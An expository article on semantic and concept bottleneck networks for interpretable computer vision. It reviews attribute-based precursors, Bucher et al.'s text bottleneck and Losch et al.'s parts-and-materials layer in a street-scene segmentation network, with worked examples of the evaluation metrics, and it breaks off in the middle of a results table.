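# Semantic bottleneck networks for interpretable vision

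## What a semantic bottleneck is and where the idea came from

A semantic bottleneck is a human-readable intermediate stage in a computer vision system through which all information used for the prediction must pass. The system first turns an image into concepts, which are named, human-recognisable properties such as "wheel", "metal" or "black wing". It then computes its answer from those concepts alone. The purpose is to let people inspect how the system reached its answer. For example, someone who wants to know why it labelled a photograph "bus" can look at the concept values behind the label, and can change one to see whether the label changes.

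In *Semantic bottleneck for computer vision tasks*, Bucher, Herbin and Jurie (2018) introduced the term "semantic bottleneck" for a system that replaces a picture with a written caption and a series of questions and answers. In *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output*, Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2019) added a layer that represents object parts and materials to a network that labels street scenes. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) then studied the general form, in which a model predicts a list of concepts and uses only that list to predict the target.

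### Why ordinary layers are hard to read

A neural network for vision is a chain of layers. The first layer takes the pixel values, each later layer takes the previous layer's output, and the last produces the answer, such as a score for each class. A layer's output consists of channels. Each channel is a feature map with one number for each region of the image, or a single number if the network has already pooled the regions. End-to-end training adjusts all the layers at once so that the final answers match the task labels, and nobody specifies what a channel in the middle should represent. Losch and colleagues see this as both the main obstacle to inspectable systems and the source of the networks' accuracy.

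Training usually produces a distributed representation, in which one concept is spread over many channels and one channel takes part in many concepts. Suppose that wheels raise channels 17 and 203, while windows raise channel 17 and lower channel 203. A high value in channel 17 then leaves open whether the picture contains a wheel or a window. The next layer can still separate the two because it uses weighted sums of all the channels. If h is the list of channel values and W the weights of the next layer, one can mix the channels with any invertible matrix R and undo the mixing in the weights, since (WR⁻¹)(Rh) = Wh. Training on the task labels therefore does little to favour the version in which each channel has its own meaning. Only some channels come to respond to recognisable objects, textures or colours.

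The number of features adds to the problem. PSPNet, the street-scene network that Losch and colleagues modified, has between 128 and 4,096 features at the points where they tried to insert a readable layer. The main version of their layer had 70 concepts. A person trying to understand a puzzling case can go through 70 named concepts far more easily than 4,096 unnamed features.

### One route from image to output

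In the notation of Koh and colleagues, a bottleneck model has the form

y = f(g(x)).

Here x is the image, a list of d numbers. The upstream part g turns x into k concept values, and the downstream part f turns those values into the output y. Since f receives only g(x), two images with the same concept values must get the same output, however different they look.

An invented example shows why this is useful. A photograph shows a bicycle with a black bag strapped into its frame. The network uses three concepts, "wheel", "pedals" and "engine", to distinguish two classes, bicycle and motorcycle. The upstream part misclassifies the bag as an engine and outputs 0.9 for wheel, 0.2 for pedals and 0.8 for engine. The downstream part computes a motorcycle score, s = engine − pedals, and outputs motorcycle whenever s is above zero. Wheels get no weight because both vehicles have them. The score is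 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the network incorrectly outputs motorcycle.

A person who notices the bag can set "engine" to 0. The score becomes −0.2 and the answer changes to bicycle. Changing a bottleneck value by hand and recomputing the output is called an intervention. Its effect depends only on f and the concept values, so the same edit has the same effect on every photograph with these three values. Anyone who reads the formula can also tell beforehand that changing "wheel" will not change the answer.

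A multi-task model can produce the same list of concepts, but its shared layers feed two separate outputs, one for the concepts and one for the class. If the class score for the photograph is again 0.6, setting "engine" to 0 leaves it at 0.6, because no later computation uses the "engine" value. The concept list may be accurate and may look like an explanation, but the model did not use it to compute the class.

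If the model has a side channel, a route from image to output that bypasses the bottleneck, the edit still changes the score but may not change the answer. Suppose the score is s = engine − pedals + r(x), where further layers compute the number r(x) directly from the pixels. If r is 0.5 for this photograph, the edit lowers the score from 1.1 to 0.3, and the answer is still motorcycle. For a second photograph with identical concept values but an r of 0.1, the edit lowers the score from 0.7 to −0.1, and the answer flips. The outcomes differ because of r, which is not a named concept. r may also respond to the bag, so that the evidence the person deleted from the concept list still reaches the output. Koh and colleagues therefore hold that nobody can intervene on a single concept in isolation in such a model.

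The looser designs can still be more accurate. On a task of naming 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues measured an error of 16.2% for a multi-task network, 17.5% for a standard network without concepts and 19.9% for their best bottleneck. On knee x-rays, the bottleneck had a slightly lower error than both. A developer who cares only about accuracy may have good reason to use concept labels without a bottleneck.

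The form f(g(x)) makes the output depend on x only through g(x), but it doesn't determine what the values in g(x) represent. Whether the number labelled "engine" tracks engines depends on how well g has learned the concept. If g has learned it badly, intervening on that number still changes the output, but a person learns little about engines from the change.

### Attributes before deep networks

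The idea of predicting properties first and the answer second is older than its current name. In *Attribute and Simile Classifiers for Face Verification*, Kumar, Berg and colleagues (2009) used it to decide whether two photographs show the same person. They trained 65 separate classifiers for attributes such as "male", "bangs" or "eyeglasses", ran all of them on both photographs, and gave a final classifier the two lists of scores to compare. Concept supervision, meaning training on examples labelled with the concepts, was already the expensive part. Each attribute needed at least 1,000 labelled faces. Paid online workers supplied more than 125,000 labels in a month for under $5,000, and the researchers kept a label only if three workers agreed on it.

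On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a benchmark of 6,000 test pairs, the attributes gave 83.62% accuracy, better than any earlier method, so readable features were no handicap in 2009. Accuracy on individual attributes ranged from 95.5% for "colour photo" down to 64.5% for "wavy hair". Kumar and colleagues also saw that many cues to identity are hard to put into words, so they added "simile" classifiers, which score how closely a nose or a mouth resembles that of a reference person. The combination reached 85.29%. The system was not a pure bottleneck in the sense used here, because the final classifier also received six inputs that were not attributes, including the angles of the head and a quality measure based on the size of the image file. These inputs improved the results slightly.

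Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, used the idea for a different purpose, to recognise classes for which they had no training images. They collected over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal and used a table from earlier psychological research that links each animal to 85 attributes. Their direct method trains one classifier per attribute on the animals in the training set. For a new picture, it predicts all the attributes and picks the animal whose row in the table fits them best. Here f is little more than a comparison with a table that people wrote, so it is as readable as the concepts, and adding a class requires only a new row.

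Gao's (2016) course slides on the paper, *Learning To Detect Unseen Object Classes by Between-Class Attribute Transfer*, give the accuracy of this direct method as 40.5%, compared with 10% for guessing. An indirect method, which first compares the picture with the known animals and infers the attributes from them, reached 27.8%, and ordinary classification reached 65.9%. The table lists attributes by class, so every image of an animal has the same attribute values whether or not the attributes are visible in it. This saves a great deal of labelling, but it trains the classifiers to predict attributes that some pictures do not show.

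*Object Bank* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2010) described whole scenes by the objects in them. It ran 200 ready-made object detectors over an image at 12 scales, divided each resulting map into 21 cells at three levels of detail, and recorded the strongest response in each cell. A linear classifier then used these responses to name the scene. On MIT Indoor, a collection of 67 kinds of room and other indoor places, it scored 37.6%, against 26% for the best earlier result. Detectors with random weights did clearly worse, so the gain came from the learned object detectors and not merely from the layout of the features. But the description of one image contained about 50,000 numbers (200 × 12 × 21), too many for a person to read, even though each referred to a named object and a place in the image. Li and colleagues dealt with this by penalising the classifier for using many objects, so that only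 a few affected its decision for each kind of scene.

Deep networks then overtook these systems. *DeepFace* (Taigman, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reached 97.35% accuracy on the same face benchmark with a nine-layer network that learned its features from aligned pixels. *Learning Deep Features for Scene Recognition using Places Database* (Zhou, Lapedriza and colleagues, 2014) reported new best results on several scene collections, including MIT Indoor. According to Koh and colleagues, this history made it seem necessary to trade accuracy for interpretability, and concept-based models were still used mostly when there were few training examples.

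The systems with readable layers that lost in 2014 also had small datasets and weak, hand-designed image features, so their results don't show that the readable layer itself was to blame. DeepFace learned from four million labelled faces, far more than the attribute classifiers had, and Object Bank's detectors had one to two hundred images each. Zhou and colleagues found that training data made a large difference even within a single network design. Trained on millions of scene pictures, the network scored 66.2% on a test of 205 scene types, while features from the same design trained on pictures of objects scored 49.6%. Nobody had yet put a readable layer on top of a strong deep network and measured the effect on accuracy, which is the experiment described in the semantic bottleneck papers.

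### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

Most work on understanding deep networks has instead used post-hoc interpretation, which explains a finished model without changing how it computes. Losch and colleagues divide this work into attribution, which marks the parts of the input that mattered for a decision, often as a heat map, and attempts to assign meaning to single channels or groups of channels. Post-hoc interpretation is practical because it preserves the model's accuracy, requires no retraining, and works on systems already in use.

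Post-hoc analysis can only find concepts that the network already represents. A common tool is the linear probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a concept from a weighted sum of a layer's channels. Koh and colleagues applied probes to a standard bird network and got an average error of 9.3% over 112 attributes, compared with 3.4% or less for bottlenecks trained on those attributes. Probes also did worse than bottlenecks on knee x-rays. A more complex probe might have recovered more, so the result does not prove that the information was missing, but it suggests that concepts are read less accurately from a standard network after training than from a bottleneck. Even when a probe is accurate, changing its output does not affect the network's prediction, just as in the multi-task model.

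The alternative is to build a model whose own computation is readable. Some designs let training discover the readable units, such as prototypes. Losch and colleagues object that people are not guaranteed to understand what training finds, so they fix what the units represent in advance. This brings back the labelling work required in 2009 and limits the model to the properties someone thought to list. Bucher and colleagues place their bottleneck in both traditions because its text is a justification that people can read and the prediction also "causally relies" on it.

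### How the results are scored

Mean average precision (mAP) is one of a few standard scores for comparing readable models with ordinary ones, and it applies where an image can have several labels at once. For each class, one ranks all test images by the model's score for that class. At every position where a correct image appears, one notes the precision, which is the share of images so far that are correct. The average of these values is the class's average precision, and the mAP is the mean over all classes. Suppose two of four images contain a dog, and the model ranks them first and third for "dog". The precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, so the average precision is 0.83. If the only image with a ball ranks second for "ball", that class gets 0.5. The mAP over the two classes is 0.67.

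Segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, needs other measures. One is pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly. In an image with 90 pixels of road and 10 of bicycle, a model that labels all the road correctly but labels 5 of the bicycle pixels as road has a pixel accuracy of 95%.

Intersection over union (IoU) for a class is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union. For the bicycle, the overlap is 5 pixels and the union is 10, which gives 0.5. For the road, it is 90 over 95, or 0.95. The mean over classes, mIoU, is 0.72. A model that labelled the whole image "road" would still have a pixel accuracy of 90%, but its mIoU would drop to 0.45, because the bicycle's IoU of 0 counts as much as the road's 0.90.

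Pixel accuracy and mIoU can move in opposite directions. When Losch and colleagues trained the unmodified PSPNet for longer, pixel accuracy on street scenes rose from 95.2% to 95.6% while mIoU fell from 78.5% to 76.2%. They attribute this to the training objective, which rewards correct pixels regardless of how evenly the errors fall across classes. So if mIoU falls after someone inserts a bottleneck and retrains the network, some of the drop may come from the retraining alone.

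## Bucher et al. 2018: classifying an image from a caption and ten answers

Bucher and colleagues placed text between a deep image network and its output, and measured how much this reduced accuracy. For each photograph, their system generates a one-sentence caption and ten questions with answers, then works from this text alone. One version labels the objects in an image, and another finds images with similar content.

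The text replaces the attribute lists in older systems. Bucher and colleagues considered most attribute vectors unreadable. They found the direct method of Lampert and colleagues readable but too inaccurate. A sentence is easy to read and can name anything in the system's vocabulary. But captions are short, and captioning systems tend to produce similar sentences for images that share one object, even if the images differ in other ways. The questions are meant to bring out details that the caption omits.

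### One photograph, from pixels to labels

Bucher's doctoral thesis, *Apprentissage et exploitation de représentations sémantiques* (2018), gives a complete example using a photograph of a man playing tennis. The image first passes through VGG-19, a 19-layer network already trained to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. VGG-19 turns the image into 4,096 numbers, and one more layer reduces these to 512. Bucher and colleagues left VGG-19 unchanged and trained only the extra layer.

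A captioning model then generates a sentence from the 512 numbers. It uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running memory. At each step it picks the most probable next word, which becomes its next input, until it picks the full stop. For the tennis player it produces "a man that is on a tennis court with a racquet". Always picking the most probable word saves computation but makes a few captions ungrammatical.

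Next, a question generator combines the image with the caption. If v is the list of 512 numbers for the image and c is a list of the same length that encodes the caption, the generator starts from the state

y₀ = v ⊙ c,

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. It turns this state into a question, here "can you see his racquet?". A visual question answering model, which takes an image and a question and generates an answer, outputs "yes". The generator then updates its state with the encoded question q and the encoded answer a,

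yₖ = LSTM(yₖ₋₁, [qₖ, aₖ]),

and produces the next question from the new state. It stops after ten rounds.

Some questions can be understood only from earlier ones. The second question about the tennis player is "what color is it?", where "it" is the racket. The answering model therefore generates each answer from the product v ⊙ qₖ ⊙ hₖ, where hₖ is the average of the encoded questions and answers so far. The history helped only partly here, since the answer names the racket's brand instead of its colour. According to later answers, the ball is yellow and in the man's hand, nobody else is in the picture, and the net is not visible. The model outputs "can't tell" when asked whether the scene is indoors.

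The last component, the text encoder, is an LSTM. Its memory starts from the encoded caption, takes in the ten question-answer pairs in order, and ends as a list of 512 numbers that represents the whole text. A classifier uses this list to predict the labels "person", "sports ball" and "tennis racket". The caption mentions a man and a racket but no ball, so the only direct evidence for "sports ball" comes from the questions and answers, although the classifier could also have inferred it from the tennis court.

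The system can be written as y = f(g(x)). The upstream part g consists of the captioner, the question generator and the answering model, which all receive the image. The downstream part f, made up of the text encoder and the classifier, receives only words, so the system meets the definition of a semantic bottleneck.

The downstream part is hard to interpret. The bicycle example had a one-line formula, but this system has a recurrent network that compresses the text into 512 unnamed numbers before the classifier uses it. A person can read all the evidence the system has, but cannot look up how much the word "ball" counts for each label.

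The text encoder receives both the questions and the answers, and the generator has access to the image when it produces the questions. A question can therefore convey information about the image before the model answers it, as "can you see his racquet?" does. This is harmless because a reader can see it too, but the choice of words could in principle also carry information that a reader would miss.

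### Supervision and training

The training data come from Visual Dialog, which adds conversations to photographs from MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with labels for 80 kinds of object. Each of the about 120,000 photographs has a caption and a dialogue of ten questions and answers, all written by people, for a total of 1.2 million question-answer pairs. The dialogues were originally meant for finding one photograph in a pool of candidates, so Bucher and colleagues thought they would suit both retrieval and classification.

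This is a looser kind of concept supervision than attribute labels. People write ordinary sentences and the models learn which words go with which images, so nobody has to mark whether each photograph contains a racket. There are about ten times as many annotations as the 125,000 attribute labels that Kumar and colleagues had paid for, although this dataset already existed. The classification version also needs the 80 object labels as its task labels.

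Training has two phases. In the first, Bucher and colleagues trained the captioner and the answering model separately. They call them "oracles" because the rest of the system uses them as outside sources of knowledge, though their output can be wrong. The captioner learns to predict each word of the human caption, and the answering model each word of the human answer. Both use cross-entropy loss, −log p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct word. If the correct word is "racquet", the loss is 0.69 when the model gives it a probability of 0.5 and 0.11 when the probability is 0.9.

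In the second phase, Bucher et al. trained the question generator and the text encoder together for one task. At first, the question generator had its own loss, which compared its questions with the ones people asked about the same photograph. The text encoder had a task loss, which measured how good the labels or search results were. Once the question generator had converged, they dropped the question loss and continued with the task loss alone. The questions then no longer had to resemble anything a person would ask, as long as they helped with the task.

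This last step changed what the questions were about. Bucher and colleagues counted how often certain words appeared in the dialogues generated for each task:

| Word or topic | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Name of an object class | 88% | 78% |
| "Eating" | 39% | 28% |
| "Wearing" | 29% | 21% |
| "Playing" | 19% | 14% |
| Colour | 42% | 85% |
| "How many" | 39% | 81% |
| Indoors or outdoors | 42% | 54% |
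| Day or night | 53% | 79% |

The differences make sense. Whether someone is eating is a clue that food is present, and several of the 80 classes are foods. The colour of a car or the time of day hardly matters for listing objects but does matter for finding a similar scene. Judging by the counts, the words seem to have kept their ordinary meanings after the researchers dropped the question loss, although counts alone can't prove it. Some of the ten questions were repeats, which took up places without adding anything. Bucher and colleagues suggest penalising repetition but did not do so.

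Bucher et al. introduce the oracles as independent of the tasks but report in the experiments that they fine-tuned both on the tasks, and they do not reconcile the two statements. If the task loss was used to train the answering model, it would have rewarded answers that lead to correct labels, whether or not the answers were true of the picture. Bucher et al. also do not explain how they propagated the task loss back through the words. Choosing a word from the vocabulary is a discrete step, and gradient-based training cannot adjust a model through such a step without some workaround.

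### Finding images with similar content

The retrieval task comes from *Beyond instance-level image retrieval* (Gordo and Larlus, 2017). Earlier retrieval systems mostly looked for other pictures of the same object, such as a particular building. Gordo and Larlus wanted a system to return images with the same meaning as the query, so that a picture of zebras at a waterhole would bring up other pictures of zebras at waterholes.

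Training and testing such a system requires a measure of how similar two images are in meaning. Bucher and colleagues followed the earlier work and compared the images' human captions. They turned each caption into a list of numbers, one per vocabulary word, weighting rare words such as "zebra" more heavily than common ones such as "a" (tf-idf). The similarity of two images is the dot product of their lists.

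Training uses triplets of images: a query q, an image d⁺ that should be similar to it and an image d⁻ that should be less similar. If φ is the list of 512 numbers that the text encoder produces for an image, the loss is

L = max(0, m − φ(q)·φ(d⁺) + φ(q)·φ(d⁻)).

The number m is a margin, which the researchers set between 1 and 2. Suppose m is 1, the similar image scores 2.5 and the dissimilar one scores 1.9. The order is already right, but the gap is only 0.6, so the loss is 1 − 2.5 + 1.9 = 0.4, and training continues to push the two scores apart. When the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the triplet has no further effect. Bucher and colleagues found it useful to pick triplets with a large loss more often.

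They scored the results with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). This measure adds up the relevance of the images at the top of the list, giving less weight to lower positions, and divides the sum by the sum for the best possible order. Suppose the first three results have relevances of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. The usual version of the measure divides the relevance at position i by log₂(i + 1), so the sum is 0.9 + 0.06 + 0.25 = 1.21. The best order would give 1.27, so the NDCG is 0.96. The area under the curve combines the results for lists of 1 to 128 images.

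| What the system compares | Top 8 | Top 32 | Top 128 | Area under curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image features | 47.6 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 72.7 |
| Image features and generated caption | 57.0 | 58.5 | 63.3 | 75.1 |
| Generated caption only | 55.1 | 56.3 | 62.4 | 73.6 |
| Generic questions and answers only | 41.8 | 50.4 | 57.7 | 65.7 |
| Task-adapted questions and answers only | 45.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 | 71.9 |
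| Caption, questions and answers, by word counts | 54.9 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 75.1 |
| Caption, questions and answers, by text encoder | 59.3 | 61.7 | 67.1 | 79.9 |

The first two rows use the methods of Gordo and Larlus, and the last is the complete system, which did best at every list length. Fine-tuning for the task raised the score of the questions and answers by 6.2 points. The trained text encoder scored 4.8 points higher than a plain comparison of weighted word counts on the same text. In one example, the caption left out the drinks in a picture, but the questions covered them.

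Bucher and colleagues report the gain over image features as 4.8% in their results and as 10% in their introduction. The first figure is the difference in points between their method's score, 79.9, and the 75.1 for image features combined with a generated caption. Image features alone scored 72.7, which is 7.2 points below their method. Since 7.2 is 9.9% of 72.7, the 10% is probably a relative gain over image features alone. But they also trained a simpler similarity measure directly on the VGG-19 features, and may have meant the gain over that baseline.

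The description worked better than the image, even though the system computes the text from the image, so the text cannot contain anything about the picture that the pixels lack. One likely reason is that the text drew on over a million human questions and answers, which the image-based methods did not use. Another is that the test defines similarity by the captions people wrote, which favors a system that learned to write such captions. Even the generated caption alone did slightly better than image features. The image-based method shared some of this advantage, because Gordo and Larlus had trained it to match a similarity based on captions. The result therefore shows that a text bottleneck need not hurt performance when similarity depends on how people describe the images. It is much weaker evidence about finding pictures that look alike.

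### Labelling the objects in an image

Classification is a harder test for the text, because the system has to decide whether each of the 80 kinds of object appears anywhere in the image. A classifier trained on VGG-19 image features reached an mAP of 61.1. The caption alone gave 51.6, and the questions and answers alone gave 49.9. Together they reached 56.0, so the bottleneck lowered the mAP by 5.1 points, or about 8%.

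The gain from combining the two texts suggests that they contain partly different information. In some examples, the dialogue corrected a wrong caption or mentioned objects that the caption had missed. The 1.7-point difference between the caption alone and the answers alone deserves less weight, since Bucher and colleagues ran each experiment only once to limit computation. They do report that performance was very stable in practice.

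Bucher had earlier tried a version without any free text. He took the 10,000 most frequent question-answer pairs from a different dataset, such as "What animal is on the image?" with the answer "dog", and had an answering model estimate how probable each pair was for a given photograph. A classifier that used only these probabilities reached an mAP of 52.8. Each probability had a clear meaning, but 10,000 were too many for anyone to read for one photograph, and Bucher called the choice of the most frequent pairs arbitrary. The later system did better with one sentence and ten pairs. Its different training data may explain some of the improvement, but the result shows that a classifier using a text short enough to read can be at least as accurate as one using a very long list of scores.

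Giving the classifier the image features along with the text raised mAP to 64.2, which is 3.1 points higher than with image features alone. The gain most likely comes from the extra human supervision behind the text. But the image features bypass the text, so correcting the text in this version may not correct the labels.

Bucher and colleagues also replaced the generated text with captions and dialogues that people had written for the same photographs. The mAP rose from 56.0 to 72.2, which is 11.1 points above the score with image features. The text encoder and classifier can therefore do much better when they receive better text. Most of the loss in accuracy occurs earlier, when the captioner, question generator and answering model turn the image into words. The limit of one sentence and ten answers does not explain why the bottleneck did worse than image features.

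The experiment measures how well this text format can work when the description is good. It replaced both the questions and the answers, so it doesn't show whether the system mainly needed better questions or more accurate answers. It also doesn't show that text is a better basis for classification than pixels, because the texts came from people, who recognise far more in a photograph than VGG-19 does. A better image network would also raise the 61.1. Better captioners could likewise raise the 56.0, and later caption-based models depend on such captioners.

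Even with human text, the score stayed well short of 100. Someone who describes a kitchen in one sentence and ten answers has no reason to mention every spoon, but the labels may still include it. Similarly, in one failure that Bucher and colleagues present, the caption and answers were consistent but didn't contain enough information to predict the label "giraffe". In another, the text itself was wrong and led to wrong labels. The bottleneck lets a developer tell these failures apart and choose the right fix, which is more informative questions for the first and a more accurate captioner or answering model for the second.

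### Predicting when the labels are wrong

Bucher and colleagues held that an explanation should help people notice when a system fails, and they tested this on 1,000 randomly chosen test images. Users saw each image with its generated caption and dialogue, then marked each of the 80 labels as a false negative, a false positive or correct. A false negative meant the text missed an object in the picture, such as a horse, and a false positive meant it mentioned an object that was not there, such as a car in a kitchen. The researchers then compared these judgements with the classifier's actual errors.

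They also trained an automatic detector, a linear classifier for each label with the same three options. The table gives the counts for both. Precision is the share of flags that marked a real error, and recall is the share of real errors that were flagged.

| Judged by | Type of error | Real errors | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | False negative | 614 | 379 | 308 | 81% | 50% |
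| Users | False positive | 588 | 485 | 213 | 44% | 36% |
| Detector | False negative | 614 | 490 | 250 | 51% | 41% |
| Detector | False positive | 588 | 530 | 180 | 34% | 31% |

Bucher and colleagues report that users found half of the failures with a precision of about 60%. The precision is right for both types of error together, since 521 of 864 flags were correct. However, users found half of only the false negatives, and 43% of all errors (521 of 1,202). The researchers also write that the detector found about 41% of false positives with a precision of about 51%. By their own counts, those figures are for false negatives, and the detector did worse on false positives.

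Precision of 44% or 34% means that both the users and the detector did far better than chance, because errors were rare. The classifier made 80,000 decisions across 1,000 images and 80 labels, and got only 1.5% of them wrong. Someone who flagged decisions at random would therefore have been right about 1.5% of the time.

The researchers then used the flags to reject doubtful predictions. In one version they removed only the suspicious label, and in the other, the whole image if any of its labels looked suspicious. For comparison, they rejected predictions on which the classifier's confidence was low, with the threshold set so that this method rejected as much as the detector did.

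| Method | mAP after rejecting labels | Labels kept | mAP after rejecting images | Images kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 54.3 | 100% | 54.3 | 100% |
| Users | 84.2 | 96% | 86.1 | 53% |
| Detector | 79.8 | 93% | 81.7 | 49% |
| Confidence threshold | 66.1 | 93% | 73.5 | 49% |

Removing 4% of the labels can raise mAP by 30 points because most objects appear in few of the images, so a handful of errors can greatly lower the average precision for a class. In the earlier example with two dog pictures, removing the wrong picture in second place would raise the average precision from 0.83 to 1. Rejecting a dog picture that the model had ranked last would also raise the score, because the test would no longer include it. The 84.2 is thus a score on an easier test and does not mean that the classifier improved. The 4% is also hard to reconcile with the 864 flags, which are only about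 1% of 80,000 decisions, and Bucher and colleagues do not explain the difference.

At the same rejection rate, the detector did 13.7 points better than the confidence threshold on labels and 8.2 points better on images. Users did even better at a lower rejection rate. A developer who can have people check the predictions would therefore gain more from their judgement than from the classifier's confidence scores.

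The text may not have been what helped the users, because they could also see the image. Someone who saw a horse in the photograph could have noticed that "horse" was missing from the predicted labels without reading any text. Measuring what the text contributes would require a comparison group that saw only the image and the predicted labels, and Bucher and colleagues did not include one.

The study also had no group that saw the text without the image, so it cannot show how well people can detect errors from the text alone. Some errors can be detected this way, such as a caption that puts a car in a kitchen. But if an otherwise plausible text leaves out a horse, a reader cannot know that the horse is missing without seeing the image. Users were best at finding such omissions, with a precision of 81%, which suggests that they relied heavily on the image. People who have to look at every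 photograph to check the labels could often write the labels themselves.

The detector raises the same problem. Its input was the image and the text encoder's final list of 512 numbers, so it never used the words in readable form. The confidence threshold used scores that the classifier had computed from the text alone. Adding image features to the text raised mAP from 56.0 to 64.2 in the main experiment, so the detector may have beaten the threshold because it had the image. Testing a detector with only the image, or only the text, would have helped show whether this was the reason.

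In 272 cases, users flagged a false positive that the classifier had not made. Some of these may be careless judgements. In others, the text probably mentioned an object that was not in the image, but the classifier did not output the label. The text shows what information the classifier had, but not how much weight it gives each word, so a reader can only roughly predict its output.

### Turning zebras into cows

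Because the downstream part uses only words, a person can change its output by editing them. Bucher and colleagues demonstrate this with a search that starts from a picture of zebras. They edited two of the generated answers, changing the animals to cows and increasing their number by one. When they ran the search again, the results changed accordingly.

This is an intervention like those on concept lists, but the person can use any word the text encoder has learned instead of being limited to a fixed list. Users of Gordo and Larlus's model could similarly add a text modifier to a query image, but the image remained part of the query, including whatever its features encoded about zebras. The system of Bucher and colleagues searches with only the text, so an edit can remove the zebras completely.

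Editing the text has the intended effect only if the person changes every mention of the object. The caption and several of the ten answers may refer to the same animal, and an answer about black and white stripes would still suggest a zebra after someone had replaced the word itself. A list of concepts with one value for "zebra" is easier to edit, although a separate value for "stripes" would cause the same problem. Because each question depends on the earlier answers, the person must also choose whether to keep the later questions or let the system generate new ones after the edit. The answering model would use the image to answer any new questions, and might mention zebras again. Bucher and colleagues do not say which option they chose. They also present the edit as a single example and did not measure how often such edits produce the intended results.

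## Losch et al. 2019: a layer of parts and materials inside a street-scene network

Losch and colleagues gave each small region of an image 70 scores, one for each of 59 object parts and 11 materials, such as "car wheel", "roof" or "metal", whereas Bucher and colleagues described the whole image in words. Their task was to label every pixel of a street scene with a category such as road, building or person, which depends on where the wheels are as well as whether the picture contains any. They started from PSPNet, an existing network that was already one of the strongest for this task, so they could measure how much accuracy it lost when all the information had to pass through a readable layer.

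### Building the layer in three steps

*Pyramid Scene Parsing Network* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2016) introduced PSPNet, a network designed to take account of an object's surroundings. In one of the paper's examples, an earlier network labelled a boat on a river as a car because of its appearance. PSPNet first runs the image through a residual network, a standard design with many layers in successive stages. The residual network outputs a grid of features with one position for each block of 8 × 8 pixels. A pyramid pooling module then averages the features over the whole image and over grids of 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 regions, and attaches these averages to the features at every position. The last few layers use the result to choose a class for each pixel.

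Losch and colleagues began with a PSPNet already trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs with 19 classes. It has 5,000 images with precise pixel labels and 20,000 with rough ones. They then chose a layer, froze everything up to that point, and trained linear detectors on the features there. If h is the list of channel values at one position of the grid, the detectors compute

p = Wₚh + bₚ and m = Wₘh + bₘ,

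where p contains the 59 part scores and m the 11 material scores. Parts and materials have separate training losses because the same pixel can be both "car door" and "metal".

In the earlier example, wheels raised channels 17 and 203, while windows raised channel 17 and lowered channel 203. A wheel detector can add the two channels, and a window detector can subtract channel 203 from channel 17. If each change has size 1, a wheel scores 2 on the wheel detector and 0 on the window detector, and a window scores the reverse.

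So far these detectors are ordinary linear probes, and changing their output would not affect the network's prediction. In the last step, Losch and colleagues made the prediction depend on them by passing only the 70 scores to the next layer, which they adapted to accept 70 channels instead of as many as 4,096. They then retrained all the layers after the bottleneck on Cityscapes and kept the detectors and all earlier layers frozen. PSPNet suits this method because its stages run one after another, so all the information passes through a layer placed between two stages.

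The detectors were frozen, so training on street labels could not change what the "car wheel" channel responds to. Bucher and colleagues' system may have lacked this protection, since they reported fine-tuning the captioner and answering model on the final task. Losch and colleagues mention the alternative of training a whole network from scratch with an additional concept loss, which requires careful balancing of the losses. Even with frozen detectors, the layers downstream could learn to use the scores in any way that helped, including ways that have little to do with the concept names.

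A later experiment suggests that the downstream layers used more than the strongest concept at each position. Losch, Fritz and Schiele (2021), in *Semantic Bottlenecks*, used the softmax function to convert the raw scores to probabilities before passing them on, and mIoU fell from 74.7% to 43.0% with the layer after the pyramid. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as scores of 5 and 4 (0.73 and 0.27). It also pushes all but the highest few probabilities close to zero. The downstream layers apparently relied on some of the information that softmax removes.

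### The labels behind the concepts

Losch and colleagues took their concept labels from Broden+, a dataset of 57,095 images that Xiao, Liu and colleagues assembled from older collections in *Unified Perceptual Parsing for Scene Understanding* (2018). They therefore needed no new labels, even for parts such as wheels or roofs in the Cityscapes images. The predecessor of Broden+, Broden, comes from *Network Dissection* (2017), a post-hoc method for finding which channels of a trained network respond to which concepts.

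The labels vary in quality and quantity. Xiao and colleagues kept object parts that appeared in as few as 20 images, so some detectors may have had very few examples to learn from. In pictures with material labels, some regions are unlabeled. Xiao and colleagues also merged similar materials, including stone and concrete, under one name, so a high "stone" score on a concrete wall is not an error.

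Broden+ also has labels for whole objects, such as "car", but Losch and colleagues left these out. The network already outputs "car", so a "car" channel would add little to inspect and would move the segmentation task to an earlier layer. They wanted properties one level below the classes, so that a person could see what the network based its answer on.

This exclusion is only partial, because Broden+ groups parts by the object they belong to. The 70 concepts include six kinds of wheel, for cars, vans, trucks, buses, bicycles and motorbikes, and five kinds of headlight. To tell a car wheel from a van wheel, a detector usually has to use features of the surrounding vehicle, so much of the vehicle recognition still happens before the bottleneck. A high score for "car wheel" also explains the answer "car" less well than a high score for plain "wheel" would, because it already includes part of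 the answer.

The detectors may also work less well on street scenes than on the pictures they learned from. In 2021, Losch and colleagues described the Broden images as mostly outside the domain of Cityscapes. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem in later models that also train concept detectors on an existing network's frozen features. Even if "skin" means the same in two image collections, it may look different enough in the second to mislead a detector trained on the first. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues propose training a simple classifier to tell the two collections apart. The more easily it can do this, the more concept errors they expect. Losch and colleagues ran no such test in 2019, and did not report how accurately their detectors found the concepts.

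### Accuracy at different positions

Losch and colleagues tried the 70-concept layer at six points in PSPNet. All figures are percentages on the 500 validation images.

| Position of the layer | Channels replaced | mIoU | Pixel accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bottleneck | – | 78.5 | 95.2 |
| No bottleneck, trained longer | – | 76.2 | 95.6 |
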